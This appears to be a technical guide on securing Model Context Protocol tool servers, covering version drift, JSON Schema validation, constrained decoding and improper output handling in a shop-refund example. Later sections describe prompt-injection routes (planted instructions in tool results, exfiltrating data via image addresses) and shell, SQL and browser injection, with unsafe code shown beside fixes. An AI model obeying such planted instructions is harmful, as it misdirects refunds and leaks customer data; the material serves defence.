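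Kim and Kang showed that routine operations can cause this. They put two old and two new copies of the GitHub server behind a load balancer that picked one at random. Every call that combined the new definition with an old handler requested a public repository. The mismatch disappeared when the balancer kept each client on one copy. In another test, a standard rollback on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, replaced all the new copies while calls were waiting, and every waiting call then requested a public repository.

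A forward update can also change what a call means. GPT-5.6 Sol formed 12 calls to a made-up tool and left the recipient blank, which at the time meant a safe default. While the calls waited for permission, the server changed the default recipient and sent a notice that its tool list had changed. The host kept the old arguments, and all 12 calls went to the new recipient.

MCP offers little protection here because, without sessions, nothing in the protocol ties a host to one copy of a server. The Model Context Protocol changelog encourages servers to identify themselves in every result. This can help an investigator find out which release handled the call, but the result arrives after the call has created the repository.

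The session a call reaches can change, as well as the tool's code and definitions. OpenClaw, an agent system that Kim and Kang also tested, showed identical definitions in two releases. A model requested the task list of an empty session, but a reconnection sent the call to a different session and returned that session's task in all three runs.

### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the release whose definition the model had read. It works in seven steps:

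1. The operator registers each release with a signed list of everything that determines the tool's behaviour: digests of the definition, program and configuration, plus feature flags and the outside services involved.
2. When the host fetches the tool list, a gateway in front of the server attaches a signed credential to each tool. The host keeps an unchangeable copy of the list and strips the credentials before the model reads it.
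3. When the model forms a call, the host links the call to that copy and records which effects the call may have, for example creating the repository `project-x` with private visibility.
4. A verifier checks whether one other release would stay within those limits. If so, the record names that release as the only permitted substitute. Nobody can add another later.
5. The gateway sends the call to the original release while that release still accepts calls. It checks the release's status and reserves it in a single transaction, so a shutdown can't slip in between.
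6. Once the original has fully retired, with no call still running or in doubt, the gateway may use the recorded substitute. If there is none, it rejects the call. The model must then form a new one, which goes through approval again.
7. Just before the effect, a final guard checks that the program and configuration are the ones the gateway selected.

The fourth step needs a way of predicting what a release will do. For each handler, a reviewer writes a profile of the code structures, arguments and effects it covers. Software then reads the release's source code and produces a summary of possible effects. With ⊆ meaning "contained in", the release is an acceptable substitute if

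actual effects ⊆ summarised effects ⊆ permitted effects.

The verifier checks the second relation, while the first depends on the reviewer understanding the code correctly. A call that names only `project-x` results in a private repository under the summary of GitHub 1.4.0, which is within the limits. Under the summary of 1.3.0, the same call results in a public repository, which is outside them. A call with `private: true` passes under both summaries.

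Kim and Kang compared this with simpler policies in a preregistered experiment. Six calls formed and approved under GitHub 1.4.0 were still waiting when that release was retired, leaving only 1.3.0. Three of the calls set `private: true`, and the other three omitted the field.

| Policy | `private: true` | Field left out | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | 3 stopped | 3 stopped | 6 |
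| Deny the whole release | 3 stopped | 3 stopped | 6 |
| Approve the whole release | 3 completed, private | 3 completed, public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 completed, private | 3 stopped | 3 |

The six calls are two calls to one tool, each repeated three times, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how often it would help. Exact pinning was just as safe but required three repeat approvals. Avoiding those matters to an operator with hundreds of queued calls, but hardly at all to the shop.

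The guarantee holds only if attackers can't forge credentials or tamper with the registry, every call passes through the gateway, and no route bypasses the final guard. The operator must also list every setting and outside service that can change a call's meaning. The shop can't do this for a remote server, because only the supplier knows which code is running.

Profiles also take work. Kim and Kang wrote four, each for a single path through one server, and applied them to 32 releases. The profiles worked without changes on 29. In the other three, all DBHub releases, the relevant code had moved and a person needed to review it. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so 29 out of 32 isn't a rate to expect elsewhere.

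On one machine, tying a call to its release adds only about 0.03 milliseconds, and the final guard adds about 0.3. Spread over three cloud machines, the system added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. With 32 calls at once, it handled 62.7 per cent of the traffic that the same set-up handled without the system. All calls stop if the registry fails.

### An upgrade in order

Most operators will have to manage with simpler means. The first job is to diff the specifications: the stored definitions against those of the new release, with the release notes alongside. The comparison should run in both directions, since a rollback would send calls formed under the new definition to the old code. Calls from the log provide another quick check. This script tests their arguments against the new input schema without calling the tool:

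```python
import json
from jsonschema import Draft202012Validator

with open("issue_refund_new.json") as f:
    check = Draft202012Validator(json.load(f)["inputSchema"])

with open("issue_refund_calls.jsonl") as log:
    for line in log:
        call = json.loads(line)
        for error in check.iter_errors(call["arguments"]):
            print(call["id"], error.json_path, error.message)
```

It reports a new required field or a removed `enum` value, but misses a changed default.

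Consumer contract tests can catch that. Each test records something one caller relies on, and the operator runs it against a new release before adopting it. The shop's test for `issue_refund` would refund 25 euros in a test account, then check the amount, currency and destination in the payment service's own records instead of relying on the tool's reply. At least one test should leave out every optional field so that the defaults take effect. Others should send calls the handler must refuse. Those calls would have distinguished the two Git releases, whose definitions were identical. The shop should also run the model on a batch of old customer e-mails with the new definitions, several times per e-mail because its answers vary, and compare the calls it makes.

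The next step is to make safety-relevant arguments explicit. The shop's contract can include a stricter copy of the input schema that requires `destination`, so that the host rejects any call without it. In Kim and Kang's tests, `private: true` kept the GitHub request private on both releases. Stating the setting gives no protection in the Azure case, because beta.31 hard-codes public access and doesn't read the setting. Asking the model for explicit values isn't enough either. In a test that did so, the arguments were safe, but nine of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had seen.

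Before the switch, the operator has the host stop forming new calls, let running ones finish and cancel those still waiting for approval. Somebody has to settle any call with an unknown outcome, such as a refund whose connection dropped. Then a person approves the new definitions, their digests replace the old pins, and the model forms the cancelled calls again, without carrying over any approval given under the old release.

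A supplier that updates a remote server without notice leaves no time to drain. The host can still fetch the definition again just before it sends an approved call, and refuse to send the call if the definition's digest has changed since the model read it. This check would have stopped Monday's refund if the supplier had documented the new default in the definition, but not if only the handler had changed.

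### How long to keep the old version

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, advise server authors to raise the major version number for a breaking schema change and to keep supporting the old schema while clients migrate. They base this advice on experience with production servers, not on a measurement. They suggest putting the version number in the server's reply in the opening handshake, but that reply no longer exists, so a supplier that runs two versions at once needs separate tool names or server addresses to distinguish them.

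MCP's own deprecation policy, which sets a twelve-month period before removal, is a useful model for the length of such a window. The period starts with the release of the revision that first marks a feature as deprecated, not when the decision is made. After that, the maintainers can remove the feature but don't have to. They can shorten the period to no less than ninety days if the feature has a published or actively exploited vulnerability that users can't otherwise mitigate. The 2026-07-28 revision deprecated Roots, Sampling and Logging, among other features, so without such an emergency they will remain until at least 28 July 2027.

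The policy covers features of the protocol but doesn't protect individual tools. The shop's supplier could replace `issue_refund` tomorrow without violating the policy, so the shop needs a notice period in its own agreement with the supplier.

GitLab's *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* sets out a plan to support the current and previous versions of a tool, starting with GitLab 18.6. This limits the supplier's work, but two quick releases could end support for a version within days. Some suppliers offer no old versions. *Versioning & breaking changes*, documentation from the retail-data company EDITED, describes a single MCP deployment that changes continuously. Callers can detect changes by reading a contract version and a fingerprint of the current interface from the connection, and the company marks breaking changes in a dated changelog, but callers cannot postpone a change.

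Keeping two versions also makes schema-epoch drift possible. The old version should have its own address, serve only the callers that still depend on it, and never act as a fallback for calls written for the new one. If the old version has a flaw like the one in the older Git release, the operator should shut it down at once, even if that cancels its pending calls.

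## Validating arguments and results against schemas

A pinned definition fixes a tool's schemas, and the host and server can then check every call against them. The check catches fewer errors when the schemas are loose.

### An input schema for refunds

The supplier's schema for `issue_refund` accepts any text as an order number. The stricter copy in the shop's contract, which already requires a `destination`, can close that gap and several others:

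```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {
      "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$", "maxLength": 7
    },
    "amount": {
      "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000,
      "description": "Amount in cents: 2500 means 25 euros"
    },
    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "duplicate"] },
    "destination": { "enum": ["card", "store_credit"] },
    "message": {
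      "type": "string", "maxLength": 300,
      "description": "Optional note to the customer"
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason", "destination"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

| Keyword | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|
| `required` | A refund with no destination, which would fall back on the supplier's default |
| `additionalProperties` | An invented field such as `currency`, which the handler might ignore |
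| `enum` | A reason that the shop's accounts don't recognise |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | A negative refund, or one above 500 euros |
| `pattern` | A customer's name where the order number should be |
| `maxLength` | A message several pages long |

Some of these keywords check less than they appear to. `pattern` accepts a match anywhere in the text, so without `^` and `$` it would accept a sentence that contains an order number. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so the order number also has a length limit. `format`, which can label a string as a date or an e-mail address, checks nothing by default in the 2020-12 edition.

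JSON Schema treats 25.00 as an integer. If the model sends 25.00 to mean euros, but the field expects cents, the call passes validation and the customer receives 25 cents instead of €25. The example in the description makes this mistake less likely, and renaming the field `amount_cents` would probably help more.

### A rejected call

Now the model sends `"amount": "25 euros"`, with every other field correct. The server rejects the call before the handler runs and returns this:

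```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "No refund made. amount must be a whole number of cents from 1 to 50000, for example 2500 for 25 euros."
      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The server reports the bad amount as an ordinary result with `isError` set, which hosts should show to the model. The Model Context Protocol also allows hosts to pass on protocol errors, such as code -32602 for an unknown tool, but doesn't require it. If a server reported the bad amount as a protocol error, the model might therefore not receive the information it needs to correct the call. When the shop's stricter copy rejects a call, the call never reaches the server, so the host has to write a similar result itself.

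The wording of a validation error affects what the model does next. Suppose the shop owes a customer 800 euros and the error gives only the maximum refund. The model may then send one refund of 500 euros and another of 300, both valid. A better error includes an instruction to refer larger refunds to an employee. The shop also needs a limit on the total refunded per order, which a schema for a single call cannot express.

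Operators can repair a bad call instead of rejecting it. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) scored the same runs both ways, rejecting calls that broke the schema or executing the apparently intended action. With all the tools merged into one, executing the intended action raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, by 69 percentage points. In the same arrangement, 66 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's calls were rejected, typically because it called an original tool by name instead of the merged one. In some other arrangements, rejecting the call and having the model retry worked better, by up to 13 points.

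Repairing an argument, such as by mapping an old name to a new one, is reasonable for a lookup but risky for a payment. If the amount field is in cents, software that strips "euros" from "25 euros" will pay out 25 cents. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, advises systems to stop when a check fails and to ask for clarification on safety-critical fields.

### Constrained generation

The host can also prevent the model from writing "25 euros". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In constrained generation, software turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, blocks every token that would break it. The model chooses from the remaining tokens, so it can only write a number after `"amount":`.

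The large model providers offer this as a strict mode. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, arguments will match the schema if a developer sets `strict: true` on a tool. OpenAI introduced a setting of the same name in 2024. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported a score of 100 per cent on the company's own test of complex schemas, compared with under 40 per cent for an older model.

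Constrained decoding also helps small models. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave 14 tasks to five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model produced between 11 and 14 outputs that fitted the schema without constraints, and all 14 with either of two constraint programs. In a task that involved listing the prices on a receipt, two unconstrained models wrote the prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks. With the constraint, they wrote them as numbers, and the numbers were correct.

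The host or the server must still validate the finished call separately at the boundary, because strict modes enforce only part of JSON Schema. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* lists `minimum` and `maximum` among the features that Bedrock doesn't support in constrained output. Bedrock can therefore guarantee that a refund is a whole number of cents, but not that it is 500 euros or less. OpenAI's mode also began with a subset. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, written at the launch, notes that it required `additionalProperties` to be false on every object and every field to be mandatory, so the shop's optional `message` would have needed a different schema.

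The server also can't determine how a call was produced. The call might come from a host without strict mode, a host with an outdated schema, or an attacker using the shop's stolen credentials. Even in strict mode, a reply that reaches its length limit can contain an incomplete object.

### When a constraint hides a mistake

Suppose a customer returns a lamp because it is the wrong colour, but the schema only allows the reasons "damaged", "late" and "duplicate". Without constrained generation, the model might write "wrong colour", and validation would visibly reject the call. With it, the model has to pick one of the three, so it may write "damaged", and the warehouse would throw away a good lamp. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes the same distinction: constraints help when they remove syntax errors without disturbing the task, but hurt when they turn visible format failures into valid but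 wrong decisions.

A list of tool names can cause the same problem. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that when a model must pick from ten tools, the answer most likely to be lost is that none applies. Some models already call tools when they shouldn't. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested small models on requests that the available function couldn't help with. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 79 per cent, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46 per cent. Closed lists therefore need an option for when nothing fits, such as "other" in the list of reasons and "no tool" in the list of tools.

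Researchers disagree about whether constraints also make models less accurate. Verma found that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports the opposite, that constrained models consistently did better when the prompt and the expected format matched the grammar. It also acknowledges that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning in free text. A practical compromise may therefore be to let the model reason freely first and then constrain only the arguments. *The Constraint Tax* also reports gains from delaying the constraint. Operators should still test their own model, because the effect varied so much between two models of similar size.

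### Valid calls that are wrong

Most capable models now produce calls that fit the schema, with or without constraints. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 104 tasks involving 250 tools on live MCP servers. Schema compliance ranged from 85 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and the strongest models all exceeded 98 per cent. Another model rated how correct and complete the arguments were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest rating was 0.749, for GPT-5. Fitting the schema was easier than supplying correct and complete arguments, although the rating isn't a share of correct calls and newer models have since replaced all 20.

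Verma measured valid output and correct calls separately, using a standard set of function-calling questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid JSON every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at about 55 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid output from 84.5 to 100 per cent, but correct calls only from 52 to 57.5 per cent. Verma attributes the small gain to calls that had been right in substance but badly formatted.

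Li's test is closest to the shop's situation. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. With enforcement, every output fitted the schema:

| Model | Valid output | Exactly right | Accepted when it should not have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
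| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen ordered two with avocado. Another wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries, and Qwen accepted the order instead of refusing it for safety. Enforcement lowered the share of wrongly accepted orders from 13.3 to 8.3 per cent for Llama, and slightly for Gemma, but it made no clear difference to how many orders GPT-OSS, Qwen or Llama got exactly right.

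Li's scoring was strict, counting an omitted default size as a failure, and the orders were synthetic. The models are also well behind the current best. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the results a shop would get with a stronger model, but any schema of this sort would accept the same kinds of error.

A schema can also permit an incomplete answer. One of Chavan's tasks required a web search and an e-mail, but its schema set a minimum of one call. The smallest model only searched, with or without constraints. Under one of the constraint programs, another model made both calls and received full marks for an e-mail whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

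Agents seldom recover from a valid but wrong argument. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) let agents form their first tool call, then replaced one argument with a plausible wrong value before the call ran, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. In the pairs where the altered run had no validation errors, it rose by 44.7 points. The starting rate was high partly because the test software didn't show the models the tools' schemas. When a panel of language models judged the same runs against short task descriptions, the measured rise in errors was only 2.5 points. An operator who monitors an agent with that kind of judge could miss most of the resulting errors.

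### Who validates under MCP

MCP makes the server responsible for valid inputs and results, and only recommends that the host check the results. The host and server also need to use the same edition of JSON Schema. Some implementations used to assume an older edition, draft-07, while others assumed 2020-12, and Model Context Protocol's *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect* attributes validation failures between hosts and servers to this difference. Now a schema with no stated edition counts as 2020-12, which every implementation must support. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), software that receives a schema in an edition it doesn't support must return an error.

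Checking results is worthwhile even with an honest supplier, because a faulty release may return an empty `refund_id` or one of the wrong type. The supplier's output schema for `issue_refund` requires only that `refund_id` be a string, so `""` would pass until somebody adds a `pattern` or a `minLength`. The shop should also ask the supplier to return the order number and the amount, so that the host could compare them with the call it sent. A schema can't make that comparison because it describes one piece of data at a time.

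An output schema covers only `structuredContent`. A server should also put the same data as text in `content` for older hosts, but the schema check does not verify that the two match. If a host validates the structured data but gives the model the text, the model receives unvalidated input. It is safer to build the model's input from the validated data.

A call can succeed even if its result fails validation. If the refund tool returns a malformed reply, the customer may already have the money, so the host shouldn't simply call again.

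### What full JSON Schema adds

Until this revision, MCP allowed only a few keywords at the top level of a tool's schema. SEP-2106 removed that limit, so keywords such as `anyOf`, `if` and `$ref` now work there. An input must still be an object, but a result can now be any JSON value, such as an array.

The shop can use a condition to require more evidence for one kind of refund. If a customer claims to have paid twice, the call must name the other payment:

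```json
"if": {
  "properties": { "reason": { "const": "duplicate" } },
  "required": ["reason"]
},
"then": { "required": ["duplicate_of"] }
```

The new field `duplicate_of` also has to appear in the main `properties` list. Otherwise `additionalProperties` would reject it, because that keyword does not take into account fields defined elsewhere in the schema.

Model Context Protocol warns that older hosts may reject a result that is a list, or fail to validate an input schema that uses the new keywords. A server that returns a list must therefore also send it as text. Input schemas have no such fallback, so a supplier should test new keywords with the hosts its customers run.

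The larger vocabulary also gives a malicious server new ways to attack the host. A reference to another schema (`$ref`) can point to a web address, and a host that fetched it automatically could request pages inside the operator's own network or download a file large enough to exhaust its memory. MCP forbids fetching these addresses automatically, though an implementation may offer this as an option that is off by default, preferably with a list of permitted web hosts. If validation fails because a reference is unresolved, the host should reject the schema rather than treat the missing part as allowing anything.

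External references also weaken a pin. The digest covers the address in the definition but not the schema at that address, which its owner can change at any time. An operator should refuse such definitions or ask the supplier to copy the referenced schema into them.

Composition can make validation very slow. If a schema has 30 short definitions, each requiring the data to pass the next one twice, a simple validator doubles its work at every level and makes about a billion checks (2³⁰) at the bottom. MCP recommends limiting a schema's depth, its number of parts or the time for each validation. The time limit is the most useful, because a badly written regular expression in `pattern` can also take exponentially long, even in a small, shallow schema.

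### Physical limits in a laboratory

dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, applied numeric bounds to electron microscopes. Their open-source server, NUANCE-MCP, offers 30 tools whose schemas contain physical ranges: a stage tilt between −80 and 80 degrees, for example, and an exposure between a thousandth of a second and 60 seconds. They wrote it because models readily produce well-formed calls with physically unreasonable values.

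In one test, an agent was told to tilt the stage to 95 degrees. The model made the call with `alpha_deg` set to 95.0. The server returned an error stating that the value must be 80 or less and sent nothing to the instrument. The agent then reported the rejection and proposed an angle within range. The server would have rejected the value however the user or the model had phrased the request.

Dos Reis and Dravid call this "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". A 50-second exposure is valid under the schema but may ruin a delicate specimen, which the schema doesn't describe. Their design therefore leaves room for hardware interlocks, operator approval and the facility's own rules above the schema. All their evidence comes from 120 software tests of the schemas and surrounding code, which passed against a simulated microscope. They have a patent application pending on related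 technology.

### Shape, business rules and authorization

In the shop example, the model swaps two digits and refunds order A-10432 instead of A-10423. The call has every required field, a well-formed order number and an amount of 2500 cents, so it passes schema validation and the wrong customer receives 25 euros.

Stopping this takes checks that use information from outside the call.

| Check | Question | Where it belongs | The swapped digits |
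|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Do the fields have permitted types and values? | Host and server, using the schema | Pass |
| Business rules | Was the order paid, and is this much still refundable? | Handler, using the shop's database | Pass, since the rug cost more than 25 euros |
| Authorization | May this caller act on this order for this customer? | Server, on every call | Fail, if the server knows which customer is asking |

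MCP servers can give out handles, which are identifiers for things like shopping baskets. MCP's guidance is that a handle "is a name, not a capability". Knowing a handle doesn't give a caller the right to use it, so the server should check the caller's rights each time, and do the same for order numbers.

This check is difficult in the shop because the agent uses one set of credentials for all customers, which authorizes it to refund any order. The host knows whose e-mail the agent is answering, so the supplier could add a `customer_id` argument that the host fills in and hides from the model. The handler would then compare that ID with the owner of the order. If the model chose the value, it could enter the rug buyer's ID along with the rug buyer's order, either by mistake or because a planted instruction told it to.

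A wrong refund can still pass all three checks. If the customer bought two 25-euro lamps in separate orders, only the e-mail shows which one broke. No database records whether the lamp arrived broken. The agent can ask the customer which order they mean, or an employee can look at the photograph.

### Hostile text in a valid field

The optional `message` field accepts any text of up to 300 characters, which is enough for a script that runs in the customer's browser. One of MCP's own examples, a tool named `execute_sql`, is even less restrictive. Its `query` can be any string, so the schema accepts both a command that lists today's orders and one that deletes the table.

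Using a `pattern` to ban suspicious characters is a poor defense against injection because it also rejects legitimate input. The apostrophe that can end a string in a database command also appears in the name O'Brien. Harmful text in results can pass validation too, since a delivery remark returned by `get_order` is a valid string even when it contains instructions for the model.

The shop can reduce the danger by replacing free text with choices. If `message` accepted only five standard replies, it couldn't carry a script. A field like the text in `add_note` has to stay open, so the program that later handles the text must encode it so that it can't run as code.

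## Keeping model and tool text from being executed

An interpreter is a component that acts on text as code or markup. An employee's browser acts as one when it runs a script saved with `add_note`. Database engines and shells (the programs that run typed commands) are also interpreters. Each gives certain characters a special meaning, so any program that passes text to an interpreter must keep those characters from turning the text into code.

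### OWASP's definition

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it is passed to other components. Whoever writes the prompt can influence that output, so OWASP compares the flaw to giving users indirect access to extra functions. A customer of the shop can't log in to an employee's computer, but text from the customer's e-mail can reach it through the agent's note.

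OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means trusting a model's output to be accurate or appropriate when it isn't. If the agent wrongly writes that the lamp has a five-year guarantee and an employee believes it, that is overreliance. If the note contains a script that runs in the employee's browser, that is improper output handling, even if every sentence in the note is true. The note therefore needs both fact-checking to catch the false guarantee and encoding to keep the script from running.

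The flaw ranked second in OWASP's earlier list of risks for language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM02* called it insecure output handling and defined it in almost the same words, but gave only shells and browsers as common examples. The 2025 entry added database queries, file paths and e-mail templates. In the August 2026 edition, the flaw fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), its scope grew to include terminals and programs that automatically fetch resources named in a model's output.

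The new ranking is based three quarters on practitioners' votes and one quarter on a record of 7,714 incidents. Invicti, a security vendor, attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent. A ranking only compares risks with one another, so it can't show whether this one has become rarer.

Two newer OWASP lists cover part of the problem. The list for agents, from December 2025, has an entry called Unexpected Code Execution, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents generating or running unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. OWASP (2025) cites a flaw in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, that let outsiders run code. The list for MCP, which OWASP still labels beta, has an entry for agents that build commands, scripts or code from untrusted input. Both entries deal mainly with commands and code, so a reviewer who also has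 to check web pages and e-mail templates still needs the list for language-model applications.

### How a stranger's text reaches an interpreter

In the shop, the text gets there in five steps:

1. A customer sends an e-mail, and the host places it in the model's input.
2. The model copies some of the customer's words into an argument, such as the text of a note.
3. The host checks the argument against the schema, which allows any text, and forwards the call.
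4. The supplier's software joins the text to a command, a query or a web page of its own.
5. The interpreter receives one string and can't tell which characters the developer wrote.

The error occurs when the software joins the strings, so the fix belongs there. Prompt injection can make the attack easier but isn't necessary. An agent that correctly copies a complaint into a note will also copy any script in the complaint. A filter that looks for instructions aimed at the model would miss that script.

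The damage depends on whose privileges the interpreter uses. OWASP warns that the flaw is worse when an application gives the model more privileges than its users should have. In the shop, the script runs under the employee's login, so it may be able to read other customers' records.

### Fixes for each interpreter

No single fix works everywhere, because each interpreter gives different characters a special meaning.

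| Interpreter | What goes wrong | Fix | What the fix leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | The text adds a second command | Pass the program and its arguments as a list, without a shell | The program may treat an argument as an option |
| Database | The text changes the query | Parameterized queries | Table names, and queries written entirely by the model |
| Browser | The text runs as a script | Encode the text for its exact place in the page | Links and images with harmful addresses |
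| URL fetcher | The server requests an internal address | A list of permitted destinations | Harmful content on a permitted site |
| File system | A path leads out of the intended folder | Resolve the path, then check the folder | Sensitive files inside that folder |
| Terminal | Control codes hide or forge text on the screen | Remove control characters | Misleading plain text |
| Code runner | The model's program does harm | A sandbox | Everything inside the sandbox |

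For shells, Microsoft's *MCP05* gives the example of a server that searches log files by building a command for `grep`, a search program. If the server inserts the search term into a line for the shell, punctuation in the term can start a second command, such as one that sends a file to an outsider. The safe version in Python starts `grep` directly:

```python
subprocess.run(["grep", "-F", "-e", term, "/var/log/app.log"])
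```

No shell reads the term here, so a semicolon in it can't start a new command. `-F` makes `grep` search for plain text, and `-e` marks the next item as the search term, so `grep` doesn't mistake it for an option if it begins with a hyphen. The older Git server that Kim and Kang tested made this kind of mistake. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-EXEC-01 — Prohibition of Shell Execution* calls for a code review and a practical test, in which a reviewer adds a harmless command to the input and confirms that it doesn't run.

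In a browser, the right encoding depends on where in the page the text goes. In ordinary page text, replacing `<` with `&lt;` makes the browser display the character instead of starting a tag. This doesn't stop a link whose address begins with `javascript:`, which needs no `<` and runs as code when clicked, so the page should accept only ordinary web addresses in links. Many template systems encode page text automatically, but developers sometimes turn this off to let a model's formatting through. They then need to clean the finished HTML with a library that keeps only permitted tags and attributes. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, which restricts where scripts and other content may come from.

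Images are a separate problem because a browser fetches them without a click, and an image's address can contain data. If a planted instruction gets the agent to put a customer's phone number into an image address in a note, the browser sends the number outside the shop as soon as an employee opens the record. The image is valid markup, so the page has to block images from any host not on an approved list.

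A tool that fetches web pages can reach addresses that an outsider can't, such as an administration page on the operator's own network. Getting a server to make such a request is called server-side request forgery. A list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because one machine can have many names and a permitted address can redirect to a forbidden one. The fetcher therefore has to check every redirect and connect to the same numerical address it checked. If a tool must be able to open any public page, the operator can run it on a network with no route to internal machines.

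File paths have a similar weakness called path traversal, where a path containing `..` can lead outside the permitted folder. The handler should resolve the full path, including any symbolic links, before checking that it lies inside that folder. It is simpler to have the model supply an identifier instead of a path and let the handler look up the file.

Terminals respond to ANSI escape codes, invisible sequences that set colours and move the cursor. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that the codes can clear the screen, create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code. A program should remove these codes from tool definitions, arguments and results before displaying them. Otherwise the text on the screen may differ from the call the user is about to approve.

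Encoding can't help when the model writes an entire program. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers never to run a model's output automatically in a shell or a privileged function. A coding agent can't work under that rule, so its operator needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the necessary files, no credentials, and no network access unless the task requires it. Code in a sandbox can still damage those files or return a false result. The shop's agent doesn't need tools that run shell commands or fetch any address, and OWASP recommends avoiding such open-ended tools altogether, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

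### One query, written two ways

Suppose the supplier adds a tool, `find_orders`, that lists a customer's orders for a given item. The host fills in `customer_id`, and the model supplies `item` from the customer's e-mail. The handler could build its query in either of these ways:

```python
# Unsafe: the item becomes part of the SQL
cur.execute(
    "SELECT id, total FROM orders "
    f"WHERE customer_id = {customer_id} AND item = '{item}'"
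)

# Safe: the SQL is fixed, and the values stay separate
cur.execute(
    "SELECT id, total FROM orders "
    "WHERE customer_id = %s AND item = %s",
    (customer_id, item),
)
```

A customer who asks about a "children's lamp" breaks the unsafe version because the apostrophe ends the item's name early, causing a syntax error in the database. An attacker can add SQL after the apostrophe to remove the condition that limits results to one customer, so the agent receives other people's orders.

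In the safe version, each `%s` is a placeholder for the database library, which treats whatever fills it as a value. The attacker's text is then treated as an item name that matches nothing the shop sells. If a developer replaces the comma after the SQL with Python's `%` operator, Python inserts the text into the SQL before the library receives it, and the flaw returns.

Parameters protect only values. If the model may choose the column to sort by, the handler has to pick the column's name from a fixed list, because a placeholder can't stand for a column name. If the handler searches with `LIKE`, which allows partial matches, the item `%` matches all of the customer's orders, so the tool returns more than the developer intended even though no attacker has changed the query.

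A tool such as `execute_sql` has no fixed query to protect. OWASP describes a chat feature in which a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs whatever the model writes. To prevent this, the database account has to be limited to reading selected data, with no permission to change anything. Limits on running time and the number of rows also help. A read-only mode in the server's own code is a weaker safeguard. DBHub's read-only mode let through the change that the database would have refused from an account without write permission.

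### Hostile text in tool results

Text also travels in the opposite direction, from a tool into the model's input. OWASP's list for MCP compares this to a classic injection attack in which the model is the interpreter. Database libraries can prevent injection by keeping values separate from the query, but a model has no comparable mechanism.

Encoding doesn't stop the model from obeying an instruction planted in a tool result either. "Refund this order in full" has no special characters to replace, and the model would still understand the sentence if it had some and they were encoded. The host can put markers around a result and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. This may make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but can't guarantee it won't.

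Limiting what a tool returns reduces how much hostile text reaches the model. If `get_order` returns only the date, the status and the amount, an instruction planted in the delivery remarks never reaches it. An output schema can enforce this, and the shop loses nothing as long as refunds don't depend on the remarks. Limiting length is less useful because a harmful instruction can fit in one line. The agent also has to read the customer's e-mail, which can't be limited to fixed fields in the same way because extracting them requires reading the text first.

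Provenance labels record where each piece of text came from. Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for this, and its optional annotations for result content cover only the intended audience, priority and time of last change. An operator could add a field such as `written_by`, but the model may ignore it. The label is more useful to the host, which can keep a reliable record of whether untrusted text has entered the conversation. The host can't tell which parts of the model's next answer that text influenced, so it has to treat every later call in the conversation as suspect.

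The host can use that record to tighten permissions once the model has read untrusted text. It could remove `delete_customer`, lower the limit on refunds and block any tool that sends data outside the shop. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 edition also advises designers to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

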